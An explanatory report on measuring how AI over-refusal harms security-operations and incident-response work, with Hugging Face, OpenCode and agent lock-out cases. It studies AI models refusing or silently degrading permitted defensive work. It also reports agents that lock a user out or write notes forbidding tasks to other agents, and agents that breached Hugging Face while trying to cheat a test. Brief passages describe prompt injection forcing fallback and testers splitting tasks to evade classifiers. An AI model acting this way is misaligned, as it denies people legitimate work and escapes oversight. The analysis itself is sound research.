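# Measuring the operational cost of over-refusal in security and incident-response work

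## What is over-refusal in defensive security work?

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system refuses or blocks a request it should have served, or withholds the answer. It can happen wherever companies train AI models to turn down dangerous requests, but it is a particular problem in computer security because defenders routinely handle attackers' tools and the traces they leave. Asking a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) to explain a piece of malicious software is ordinary work for a defender, yet the model or a filter around it may block the request. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which someone asks for help finding and patching a flaw in a program, and the model mistakes the request for an attempt to break in. The AI company Hugging Face met such refusals while responding to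 a live attack.

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but the harm they cause is harder to measure because it depends on which part of a security team's work they interrupt and what the team does next.

### One alert, from detection to recovery

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and starts the response to attacks. Suppose that at two in the morning a company's web server opens a command shell, which web servers rarely do, and runs a long line of scrambled text.

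The first step is detection. The server writes a record to its log, and a tool that collects logs from the whole company checks the record against its rules and raises an alert. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system. It reserves "incident" for something more serious, such as an occurrence that unlawfully jeopardises information or systems. At this stage, the team has an event and only suspects an incident. A language model could also read the logs at this point, but *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 study of 25 SOC practitioners, found that a majority rejected language models for detection and incident analysis, though most valued them for reporting and summarising threat news.

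The next step is triage, in which an analyst either closes the alert or escalates it. Most alerts are false alarms caused by harmless activity. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, write that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. Closing an alert is the dangerous choice because nobody may look at it again. A language model working as an agent can do triage by reading the alert, searching the surrounding logs itself and recommending a decision. Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack to agents of five common designs. The best of the five missed 91 of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack (40.4%). A new design, in which one agent must challenge another's verdict before a third decides, missed 3.1%. Nearly all the attack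 alerts came from scans of a web server in a single scenario, so the exact rates may not carry over to other attacks.

Our alert goes up to a second analyst, who investigates what the scrambled line does, how the attacker got in, and what else they touched. To help, a model has to read the most alarming material in the case: the decoded script, the malicious program it fetched, the web requests that exploited the flaw, and the commands the attacker typed afterwards. Analysts also seem to use models most at this stage. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries over ten months, mainly to understand low-level records and polish their writing, and made the decisions themselves. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of those queries concerned understanding,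 analysing or generating commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text. The analysts all worked at one organisation and used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

Containment means stopping the attacker from going further. The team disconnects the server, locks the stolen account and blocks the address that the script was calling. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) is about models that help operators choose such actions. A model needs the findings of the investigation and a description of the network to do this, and it may have to write commands that kill processes and cut connections, which look like sabotage out of context.

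During recovery, the team removes what the attacker left behind, patches the flaw, restores the systems and writes up the case. Nelson and colleagues note that response and recovery once took a day or two, and that recovery now often takes weeks or months. A model can draft the report if it reads the case file, including the exploit traces. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Models working alone left out critical details in 35% of cases and introduced inaccuracies in 42%, but models working with analysts saved effort and made the summaries more readable.

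### Why defensive and offensive requests look alike

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?" Persistence is whatever lets an attacker's program survive a restart. The question could come from an analyst trying to remove the program or a malware author trying to write one. These cases differ in who is asking, about whose machine and with whose permission, none of which a model can verify from the text. A statement of good intent doesn't settle the matter, since an attacker can also type "I work in security". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone who wants to fix the code or someone who wants to break in.

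Anthropic's published rules for the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 treat log analysis, SOC analysis, incident response and the reverse engineering of malware (taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does) as benign. They prohibit debugging malware, even though someone debugging malware and someone reverse engineering it both start by giving the model malicious code and asking how it behaves.

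In SOC work, the suspicious wording often comes from the attacker, in a log that the analyst attaches to a question like "what does this do?" Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

### Four ways of withholding help

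The model itself may refuse a request because its developer trained it to turn down that kind of request. The refusal then appears as a sentence in the reply, which a person sees at once but a program has to recognise from the wording. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for typical phrases of inability, policy and warning.

A classifier block occurs when a separate filter that screens a model's inputs or outputs stops the exchange. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise warns that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

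Blocks appear to users in different ways. OpenAI may first show a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, then either the answer or the line "This content can't be shown". After a run of flagged requests, it may temporarily apply the checks to everything the account sends to certain models, regardless of subject. If a customer's software calls the models through the API without identifying individual users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. One analyst's malware work could then interrupt a colleague's unrelated case. On Anthropic's API, a block arrives as a normal, successful response with "refusal" in the field for the stop reason (Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*), so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.

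Fallback passes a blocked request to another model. When filters block a cybersecurity request on Fable 5 or Opus 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes by default to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, which can trigger the same block again if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that people who bring security work to Fable 5 "should expect high fallback rates". OpenAI leaves the switch to the user, who can resend the request to a faster, less capable model. Software on Anthropic's API has no fallback unless its developer sets one up. If the developer uses Anthropic's own retry, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model for about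 an hour. Those replies name the model that answered but lack the usual fallback marker, so a developer who checks only for the marker will undercount fallbacks.

Hardest to notice is the degraded answer, which doesn't openly refuse but leaves out the detail the task needs. Some training produces such answers on purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. The training rewards each reply by the product

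reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a full account of how an exploit works scores 1.0 for helpfulness but only 0.2 for safety. It earns 0.2. A general paragraph about that type of flaw, with 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, earns 0.5, and so the training favours the general paragraph. Yuan and colleagues found that this approach made replies more helpful overall than training on flat refusals did. An analyst who needs to know which file the exploit overwrote is still no further on.

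Some degraded answers include a notice of what was left out. Without one, an analyst can spot the gap only by knowing roughly what a full answer would contain. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had a safeguard that weakened answers about building frontier AI models and did not notify the user. The software developer Simon Willison recorded that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback. The episode shows that a provider can build hidden weakening into a model, but it is not evidence of hidden weakening in security work, because Fable 5's cybersecurity fallback was already visible.

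### The safeguard's error and the SOC's error

A request is either legitimate or malicious, and the system either serves it or refuses it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The system serves it | The system refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate request** | Useful help | Over-refusal or policy block |
| **Malicious request** | Misuse | Misuse prevented |

The false refusal rate comes from the top row alone. It is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses:

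false refusal rate = legitimate requests refused ÷ all legitimate requests.

In a hypothetical month, a system receives 950 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones, and refuses 57 of the legitimate requests and 45 of the malicious ones. Its false refusal rate is 57 ÷ 950, or 6%. This is easy to confuse with the share of all requests that were refused (10.2%) or the share of refusals that were of legitimate requests (56%). Both of those figures would change if attackers sent more requests, even if the system treated defenders the same way.

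The table's categories are less distinct in practice. In a policy block, the provider intentionally refuses work that may be legitimate but that it judges too risky to allow by default. For example, Anthropic expects to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Such a refusal raises the false refusal rate even though the safeguard worked as designed. Fallbacks and degraded answers are also hard to classify as either served or refused. Campbell and colleagues counted degraded answers as refusals, and an evaluator who did not would get a lower rate from the same replies.

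"False positive" means different things for safeguards and detection tools. For a safeguard, a positive is a request that looks harmful, so a false positive is a legitimate request that it stops. For a detection tool, a positive is activity that looks like an attack, so a false positive is a false alarm. For the SOC, a false negative is a missed detection, meaning a real attack that the team doesn't recognise, or recognises too late to limit the damage.

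A safeguard's false positive can cause a false negative in the SOC. In the web server example, the first analyst gives the scrambled line to a model, and a classifier wrongly flags it. With forty more alerts waiting, the analyst finds nothing conclusive and closes the case, so the SOC misses a real attack. A manager who hears that a provider's filter produces "a few more false positives" will probably think of false alarms and some wasted minutes, and in this case would badly underestimate the harm.

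A refused analysis may well lead an agent to dismiss a real attack, because it leaves the agent without results. Tsegai and colleagues didn't study refusals, but they found that when an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five common designs treated the lack of evidence as a reason to close alerts, and closed at least 88% of those that belonged to the attack. Campbell and colleagues expect a similar problem with refusals, since an agent may fail silently and report the task complete, whereas a person can rephrase the question. This is a forecast, because their data came from people typing single requests.

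### Seconds or hours

Three measures of time show how a delay helps the attacker. Time to detect runs from the attacker's first action until the team recognises an attack. Time to contain runs from detection until the attacker can go no further. Dwell time is how long the attacker has access, from first entry to removal, although some industry reports count only the time until detection.

A refusal can lengthen the time to detect if it comes during triage, or the time to contain if it comes while the team is deciding which accounts to lock. A refusal over the final report may delay an analyst by an afternoon without helping the attacker. Campbell and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report operational impact, meaning the effect on the task, alongside the rate of wrongful refusals.

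Two SOCs with the same false refusal rate can lose very different amounts of time. Suppose each sends 500 legitimate requests in a week and has ten refused, a rate of 2%. At the first, software resends every refused request to another model, which answers within twenty seconds, so the SOC loses a little over three minutes that week. At the second, the fallback model answers nine of the refused requests just as quickly but also refuses the tenth, which is about a script found on a web server at two in the morning. The only analyst on shift spends three hours decoding the script by hand while the attacker moves on to the next machine.

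## What happened when responders were refused during real incidents?

The best-documented case comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, an intruder spent several days inside its production systems. The security team asked commercial AI models to help work out what had happened, but safeguards blocked the requests, so the team finished the investigation with a model it could run itself. The company described the incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July and in a technical timeline of 27 July.

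OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder was a group of its own models, which it was testing internally for hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. Investigators later found that roughly 1,200 agents had organised themselves into a hierarchy, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### What the responders sent, and what came back

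The team had a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face later put the total at about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, in a timeline that Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. The team wanted AI agents to use the log to rebuild the order of events, list the passwords and keys the attacker had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and extract indicators of compromise. These indicators are traces, such as addresses and file names, that help a team find the same attacker elsewhere.

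To do this, a model has to read the attacker's actual commands and exploit code, and traces of the channel the attacker used to control the machines. Hugging Face first sent this material to leading models through their providers' commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis.

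Hugging Face did not name the models in its first disclosure. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later identified them in its timeline as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic, and complained that their guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, name the same two models. None of the three gives the number of refused requests or the version of Opus. The security newsletter tl;dr sec pointed out that the timeline does not mention any OpenAI model refusing. The team may never have tried one, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI's safeguards would have treated the same log.

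It is also unclear what kind of refusal this was. Hugging Face writes that the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which sounds like a classifier block. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident and summarised it for the security training organisation SANS, writes only that the models refused. The difference affects how easily responders can recover from the refusal, because software that switches models after a refusal can detect a classifier block more reliably than a refusal written in prose.

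The team moved to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's filter. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines and used it for the whole investigation.

A refusal could have left the team with incomplete findings as well as delaying it. noze reports that the attacker had scrambled much of the data it stole, and that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in them. GLM-5.2 helped the team work out the scrambling scheme and recover the rest. A team that gave up after a refusal at this point would have had a list of stolen passwords and keys with three-quarters of the entries missing, and no obvious sign that it was incomplete. The missing entries might have done limited harm in this case, because Hugging Face replaced credentials well beyond those it knew the attacker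 had used.

Running the model in-house also kept all the attacker data, including stolen credentials, on Hugging Face's systems. A cautious team might have preferred this even if the hosted models had not refused. Attributing all the effort of switching models to the refusals would therefore overstate their effect.

### How long did the refusals delay the response?

Hugging Face says that its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days. People can easily mistake this for a measure of the harm, but it compares analysis by AI with analysis by hand. The delay that the refusals caused is a different quantity:

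delay from refusals = time the analysis took − time it would have taken if the first models had answered.

Suppose the hosted models would have finished the job in five hours, but the team instead spends one hour on blocked requests, two hours setting up GLM-5.2, and six hours completing the analysis with it. The work takes nine hours in all, so the refusals added four. If the same work takes 72 hours by hand, the company can truthfully report that AI reduced three days to nine hours, but readers couldn't work out the four-hour delay from that report. The comparison with manual work helps estimate the delay for a team with no second model, which here would be 68 hours (one hour of blocked requests plus 72 by hand, minus five).

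No published figures let us apply the formula to the real incident. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the accounts by noze, ZenML and Lee give the time of the first blocked request or the time GLM-5.2 started work. The dates give only a rough upper limit on the delay. The attacker's last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, and Hugging Face described the finished log analysis on Thursday 16 July. If the team began that analysis around the time it cut the attacker off, the blocked requests, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the analysis all fit into about three days. The refusals might have delayed the work by twenty minutes or by most of a day.

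Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes the response as delayed. Some delay is very likely, because the team prepared and sent requests that were refused, then had to get another model running. But Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't establish how long the delay was or whether it let the attacker stay inside longer.

The accounts describe one delay in the response, but it came from a failure in alerting, so blaming it on refusals is probably a mistake. According to ZenML, Hugging Face's detection system connected the warning signs but underrated their severity and didn't alert the on-call staff. The attacker was moving through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

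The order of events also suggests that the refusals did little to help this attacker. In ZenML's account, the team found the point of entry, shut down the affected service and cut network access before the forensic work began. Hugging Face says, in the passage that Schneier on Security quotes, that it obtained some of the attacker's logs while trying to stop the intrusion, so some of the material can't have been available much earlier. The two stages may still have overlapped. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun both containment and reconstruction when the companies made contact, and Lee places the refusals in the middle of the response. A slow investigation can also do damage after the attacker is out, because stolen passwords keep working until someone learns they need replacing.

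In the news article *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) writes that the company used GLM-5.2 both to detect the attack and to understand its scope. But Hugging Face credits the detection to its existing monitoring, which also uses language models, and mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the analysis that followed. There is no sign that a refusal kept the monitoring from detecting attacks, which would have been far more serious than a refusal that interrupted the investigation.

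The largest recovery job in Lee's account was rebuilding roughly a third of the team's infrastructure from clean copies, because the attacking agents had scattered test code that looked just like rootkits (malicious programs that hide deep in a system). Refusals didn't cause that work either. The attacker read five datasets connected with the test it was trying to cheat on, and Hugging Face found no changes to its public models. An evaluator who attributed even a fixed share of the incident's total cost to over-refusal would be guessing.

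Some comments on the case went further than the evidence. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". They did block defensive work, but nobody has shown how much they impaired it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads or getting your account flagged". Delangue was speaking generally and did not say that a provider had flagged Hugging Face's account. Delangue also has an interest in the matter, since the company's business depends on open models. Hugging Face was more restrained in its written disclosure, where it wrote, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company said it was passing its experience on to the providers.

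Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to recover, because it runs large models as its business and had the hardware and staff to deploy a new one during an emergency. A hospital or small manufacturer that met the same refusals would probably have waited much longer for an answer, or read the log by hand. If the delay at Hugging Face is ever published, it will be a poor guide to the delay at a typical SOC.

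### When a model stops helping partway through

Hugging Face may not be the only company to have had this trouble. The letter that opens The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that the writer's own team recently had a similar experience. OpenCode, a widely used AI agent for software developers, suffered a breach on the night of 16 October 2026. Models reportedly helped its team respond at first and then began to refuse.

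The breach itself is well documented. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that someone gained access to an old system that OpenCode was retiring. The system belonged to Console, which stores a team's shared keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. OpenCode said the incident affected 1.4% of Console users and warned them that their keys might be exposed. Poireault quotes the company's public statement, its email to customers and one of its co-founders, but none of these quotations mentions a refusal. The reported refusals can't be used to estimate operational cost because they come without a named model, a count or a time.

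The reported pattern would still matter to anyone designing a measurement. An analyst who is refused on the first question in a case loses very little and can go elsewhere, but one who is refused on the fortieth has to move the case to another model and explain again which machines are involved and what the team has already ruled out. An evaluator who tests models with single, isolated questions would never observe this extra work.

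Anthropic's screening of all of a model's input could produce this pattern, because a long investigation steadily adds attack material to the conversation. OpenAI's extra checks on an account after several flagged requests could also produce it. Poireault doesn't indicate whether either was involved at OpenCode.

Delays do more damage when keys are stolen, because whoever holds a key can use it at the owner's expense until the owner revokes it. The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode's customers to list every key they had ever stored in Console, check their usage from 16 October onward, create replacements and revoke the old keys. A model could help with nearly all of that without reading anything malicious. Refusals would do more harm at OpenCode, where somebody had to read the intruder's traces to learn which customers to warn.

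### Refusals that damage the user's own systems

In a case reported in November 2026, a swarm of AI agents did more than refuse, locking a startup cofounder out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier post about the incident by another cofounder.

hadad calls this a destructive refusal, meaning one in which the AI system acts against the user instead of simply stopping. The post gives two other examples. An agent may write notes into its memory files that prevent other copies of the agent from completing the task. A safeguard may also react to a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to steer a model) by handing the conversation to a weaker model, which is then easier to manipulate.

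hadad doesn't say what the locked-out cofounder was working on, or whether a cybersecurity safeguard played any part, so the case can't count as refused defensive work. It does show how badly a count of refusals can understate the cost. The lock-out would add one to the count, the same as a declined request to tidy up a report. It might add nothing at all if the evaluator searched replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that", since the harm came from what the agents did. Measured in time, it cost at least one person more than a day.

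Memory files can inflate refusal counts. If one agent wrongly records that a task is forbidden, every later session that reads the note may refuse it too. An evaluator would then count dozens of refusals caused by a single mistake, which the team could fix by deleting one file.

Destructive refusals may also be harder to undo than ordinary ones. According to hadad, developers train models to keep refusing when a user argues, because people trying to trick a model into misbehaving argue too. A responder whom an agent has wrongly locked out therefore can't count on persuading it to restore access, and needs another way into the system. In hadad's view, an AI should either stop and tell the user that a safeguard has intervened, or decline in words, and should leave any further step, such as banning an account, to the provider.

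For a SOC, the most worrying part of the argument is that an outsider can trigger a refusal on purpose. An attacker who expected the defenders to use a hosted model could slow the investigation by filling the logs with text chosen to trip the model's filter. If the defenders' agent could also lock accounts, a planted file that made an analyst look malicious might get the analyst locked out. hadad names no real attack of this kind. At Hugging Face, though, the ordinary traces of an intrusion stopped the models the team tried first, and an attacker who noticed this could exploit it.

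The table sets out what the public accounts of the three cases record. "Not stated" means that the accounts discussed above give no answer.

| | Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenCode, October 2026 | Agent lock-out, reported November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defensive work?** | Yes | Yes, reportedly | Not stated |
| **Requests refused** | Some, with no count | Some reportedly, with no count | Not stated |
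| **Time lost to refusals** | Not stated | Not stated | More than 24 hours without access |
| **Recovery path** | Switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Outcome** | The team finished the log analysis in hours; the effect of the refusals on the damage is not stated | Customers' keys possibly exposed; the effect of the refusals is not stated | A cofounder lost access to the startup's AI system |

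## Which refusals count as unnecessary?

Before evaluators can count over-refusals, they need a rule for which requests the model should have served. Suppose a company's own testers ask a model to write a working exploit for a flaw they want to confirm, and the model refuses. An evaluator who follows the provider's written policy will probably record a correct refusal, while one who asks whether the testers had permission will record an unnecessary refusal of a legitimate user. A third might look only at what the exploit could do. All three approaches mislabel some requests.

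### The provider's written policy

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Anthropic's reasoning | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Ransomware, log tampering, evading antivirus software, writing or debugging malware | Block |
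| **High-risk dual use** | Security professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Most use is defensive | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
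| **Benign** | Little or no chance of abuse | Log analysis, incident response, threat hunting, malware reverse engineering | Allow |

The safety margin includes requests from more than one of these categories. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1, and high-risk requests usually score above 0.8. Some score lower, so the provider blocks everything above 0.5. The band from 0.5 to 0.8 is the safety margin, and it contains a lot of harmless work along with a few high-risk requests. Anthropic's margin includes much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

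Anthropic has widened its blocking knowing that this would hinder defenders. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and it described the work the method made possible as routine and defensive. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

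Anthropic writes that its classifiers "are not intended to block" benign work, so by its own standard a block on log analysis, incident response or malware reverse engineering is an error. Yet it also warns, on a support page titled *Cyber Verification Program* and updated in October 2026, that "malware analysis or exploit validation may be interrupted by our safety classifiers". The statements are compatible because the warning describes what users should expect rather than what Anthropic intends. The published categories are the better guide to intent, since an evaluator who read only the support page could easily mistake a blocked malware analysis for a deliberate restriction.

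One of Anthropic's deliberate restrictions may explain some of these errors. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most software is distributed. Malware usually reaches analysts in compiled form too, so taking it apart can look much like searching a program for flaws to exploit. Anthropic also seems to regard its cybersecurity filters as less accurate than some of its others. It charges users for certain blocked requests in biology and two other areas, because it says its false positive rates are lowest there, but doesn't charge for the equivalent cybersecurity blocks.

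The main weakness of using the provider's policy is that the provider sets the standard it is judged by. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so a provider could lower its error rate by prohibiting more. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, including evasion of security tools. When it tested Fable 5.1 on defensive coding, it also had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. That is a sensible way to sort a large amount of traffic, but a grader that applies the provider's policy can't show that the policy is too strict.

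Policies also change quickly. Anthropic began allowing everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5, and extended this to Fable 5.1 in September. A refusal to look for a subtle flaw in source code could therefore be deliberate on Fable 5 but an error on Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of the new models could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The new rule and a more accurate classifier may both contribute to that fall, but the total doesn't show how much is due to each. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in early testing, though Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

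To compare versions, an evaluator should record the policy in force on the day of each test and keep one fixed set of labels. Evaluators also need this fixed set to compare providers, because otherwise a company with a stricter policy could report fewer errors while refusing more defenders.

### The technical content of the request

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by what the answer would let someone do, regardless of the user's stated purpose. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files containing passwords, download them, and erase the activity logs. All three complied, but they refused when the same request came with an openly malicious introduction, which a real attacker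 would leave out.

Their framework rates each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive action contribution** | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or near-full |
| **Offensive risk** | How much harm could follow if the user meant harm | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
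| **Technical complexity** | How much expertise the answer displays | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |
| **Defensive benefit** | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| **Expected frequency for legitimate users** | How often honest users would ask for this | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

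In one of Linder and colleagues' examples of ordinary SOC work, a user asks a model to search a network traffic log for signs of intrusion, check the addresses against VirusTotal (a public service that identifies malicious files and sites), and write a report. They published only the example's defensive benefit rating, so the other four ratings are illustrative.

1. **Offensive action contribution.** If an attacker sent the request, the answer might tell them whether their own traffic stood out, but it wouldn't carry out any part of the attack. The rating is none or almost none.
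2. **Offensive risk.** Even with bad intent, the report could do very little damage, so the risk is negligible.
3. **Technical complexity.** Comparing addresses with a known list follows an established procedure. Someone with one to three years of experience could do it, which makes it apprentice work.
4. **Defensive benefit.** Linder and colleagues rate this as significant, because spotting unusual traffic helps against many kinds of attack.
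5. **Expected frequency.** Analysts do this every day, so the request is extremely common.

Someone has to choose a policy to turn the ratings into a decision. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The log request easily meets both conditions, so refusing it would count as unnecessary.

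Other requests are much closer calls. Suppose an analyst asks a model to decode the scrambled line from the web server and explain how it survives a restart. An attacker could copy the technique from the answer, so the offensive contribution is minimal rather than none. The defensive benefit is moderate because the answer covers only one attack. Reasonable experts could rate the risk as low or medium, and under the strictest policy that rating decides whether the model should answer.

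That policy would also refuse to help secure a company's DNS settings, which direct internet traffic to its servers. The experts rated the request's defensive benefit as significant and its offensive contribution as almost nothing, but its risk as medium. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that the policy is too restrictive and recommend none of the three. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every rating and still disagree about which refusals were unnecessary.

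The framework has had only limited testing. Security and AI safety experts wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests, then rated them while ignoring any stated purpose. They looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment, and changed the dimensions whenever they found one, until they could find no more obvious pairs. This shows that the five dimensions capture distinctions that mattered to those experts, but not that a second group would give the same ratings or that policies built on them would refuse fewer defenders. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* presents the framework as a synthesis of expert judgment, not as an objective measurement.

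The frequency dimension is a poor guide to operational cost because, in incident response, the request an analyst makes once a year may be the one that matters most. Linder and colleagues reason that refusing an uncommon request harms fewer users, which is true across a provider's whole customer base. They also call the frequency ratings highly subjective, since experts base them on the places they have worked, and suggest replacing them with collected data.

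Rating requests one at a time can also miss harmful tasks that attackers have divided into innocent pieces. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible failures. According to Anthropic's system card, the testers in ten of them had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, always with help from a weaker model. An evaluator who judged each request only by its content would have said Fable 5.1 should answer nearly all of these requests.

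### The user's role and permission

For high-risk work such as penetration testing, Anthropic writes that what matters is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The content of a request therefore can't show on its own whether refusing it was unnecessary.

An unverified claim of authorisation can also change how a model responds. Campbell and colleagues found that, among requests with security-sensitive keywords, models refused 50.0% of those that stated an authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. When they removed such statements from a set of requests without changing the tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may treat the claims as attempts to trick them. Other models may react differently, since Anthropic reports in its system card that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus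 5. An evaluator who adds "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) to every test request could therefore raise or lower the refusal rate they want to measure. It would be better to run each request with and without the claim.

Verified access relies on a check instead of the user's claim, but many legitimate defenders haven't passed one. Anthropic's programme, for instance, offers individuals only one of its three tiers and requires separate approval for work on customers' systems, which is all an outsourced SOC does. Verification can also let through requests that should be refused, since a vetted analyst may ask about a machine outside their contract, or a thief may be using the analyst's account.

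Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5, so two people who send the same text might get different treatment even if neither has been formally verified. Evaluators should record what kind of account they used and how much history it had.

In a study built from past incidents, the evaluator already knows who the analyst was, whose server was involved and who approved the work. The evaluator can use those facts to decide whether a request was legitimate, even though the model didn't have them. A refusal may be reasonable given the information the model had and still delay the analyst by three hours.

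### Errors, safety-margin blocks and policy blocks

It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether the request was legitimate and whether the provider meant to refuse it. The first question can be judged from the facts of the case and the views of practitioners, and the second from the provider's policy. Every refusal of a legitimate request falls into one of three groups.

An **error** is a refusal of work that the provider intends to allow, such as log analysis. A **safety-margin block** is a refusal of low-risk work that the provider would prefer to allow but knowingly blocks some of the time. A **policy block** is a refusal that the provider intends, such as refusing a penetration test.

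Suppose an evaluator collects 170 legitimate requests from a SOC and sends them to a model whose provider uses Anthropic's categories.

| | Errors | Safety-margin blocks | Policy blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider's category** | Benign | Low-risk dual use | High-risk dual use or prohibited |
| **Legitimate requests sent** | 140 | 20 | 10 |
| **Refused** | 6 (4.3%) | 8 (40%) | 9 (90%) |
| **Main remedy** | Correct the classifier or the model's training | Narrow the margin, or build a classifier accurate enough to need less of one | Give vetted users access, or change the policy |

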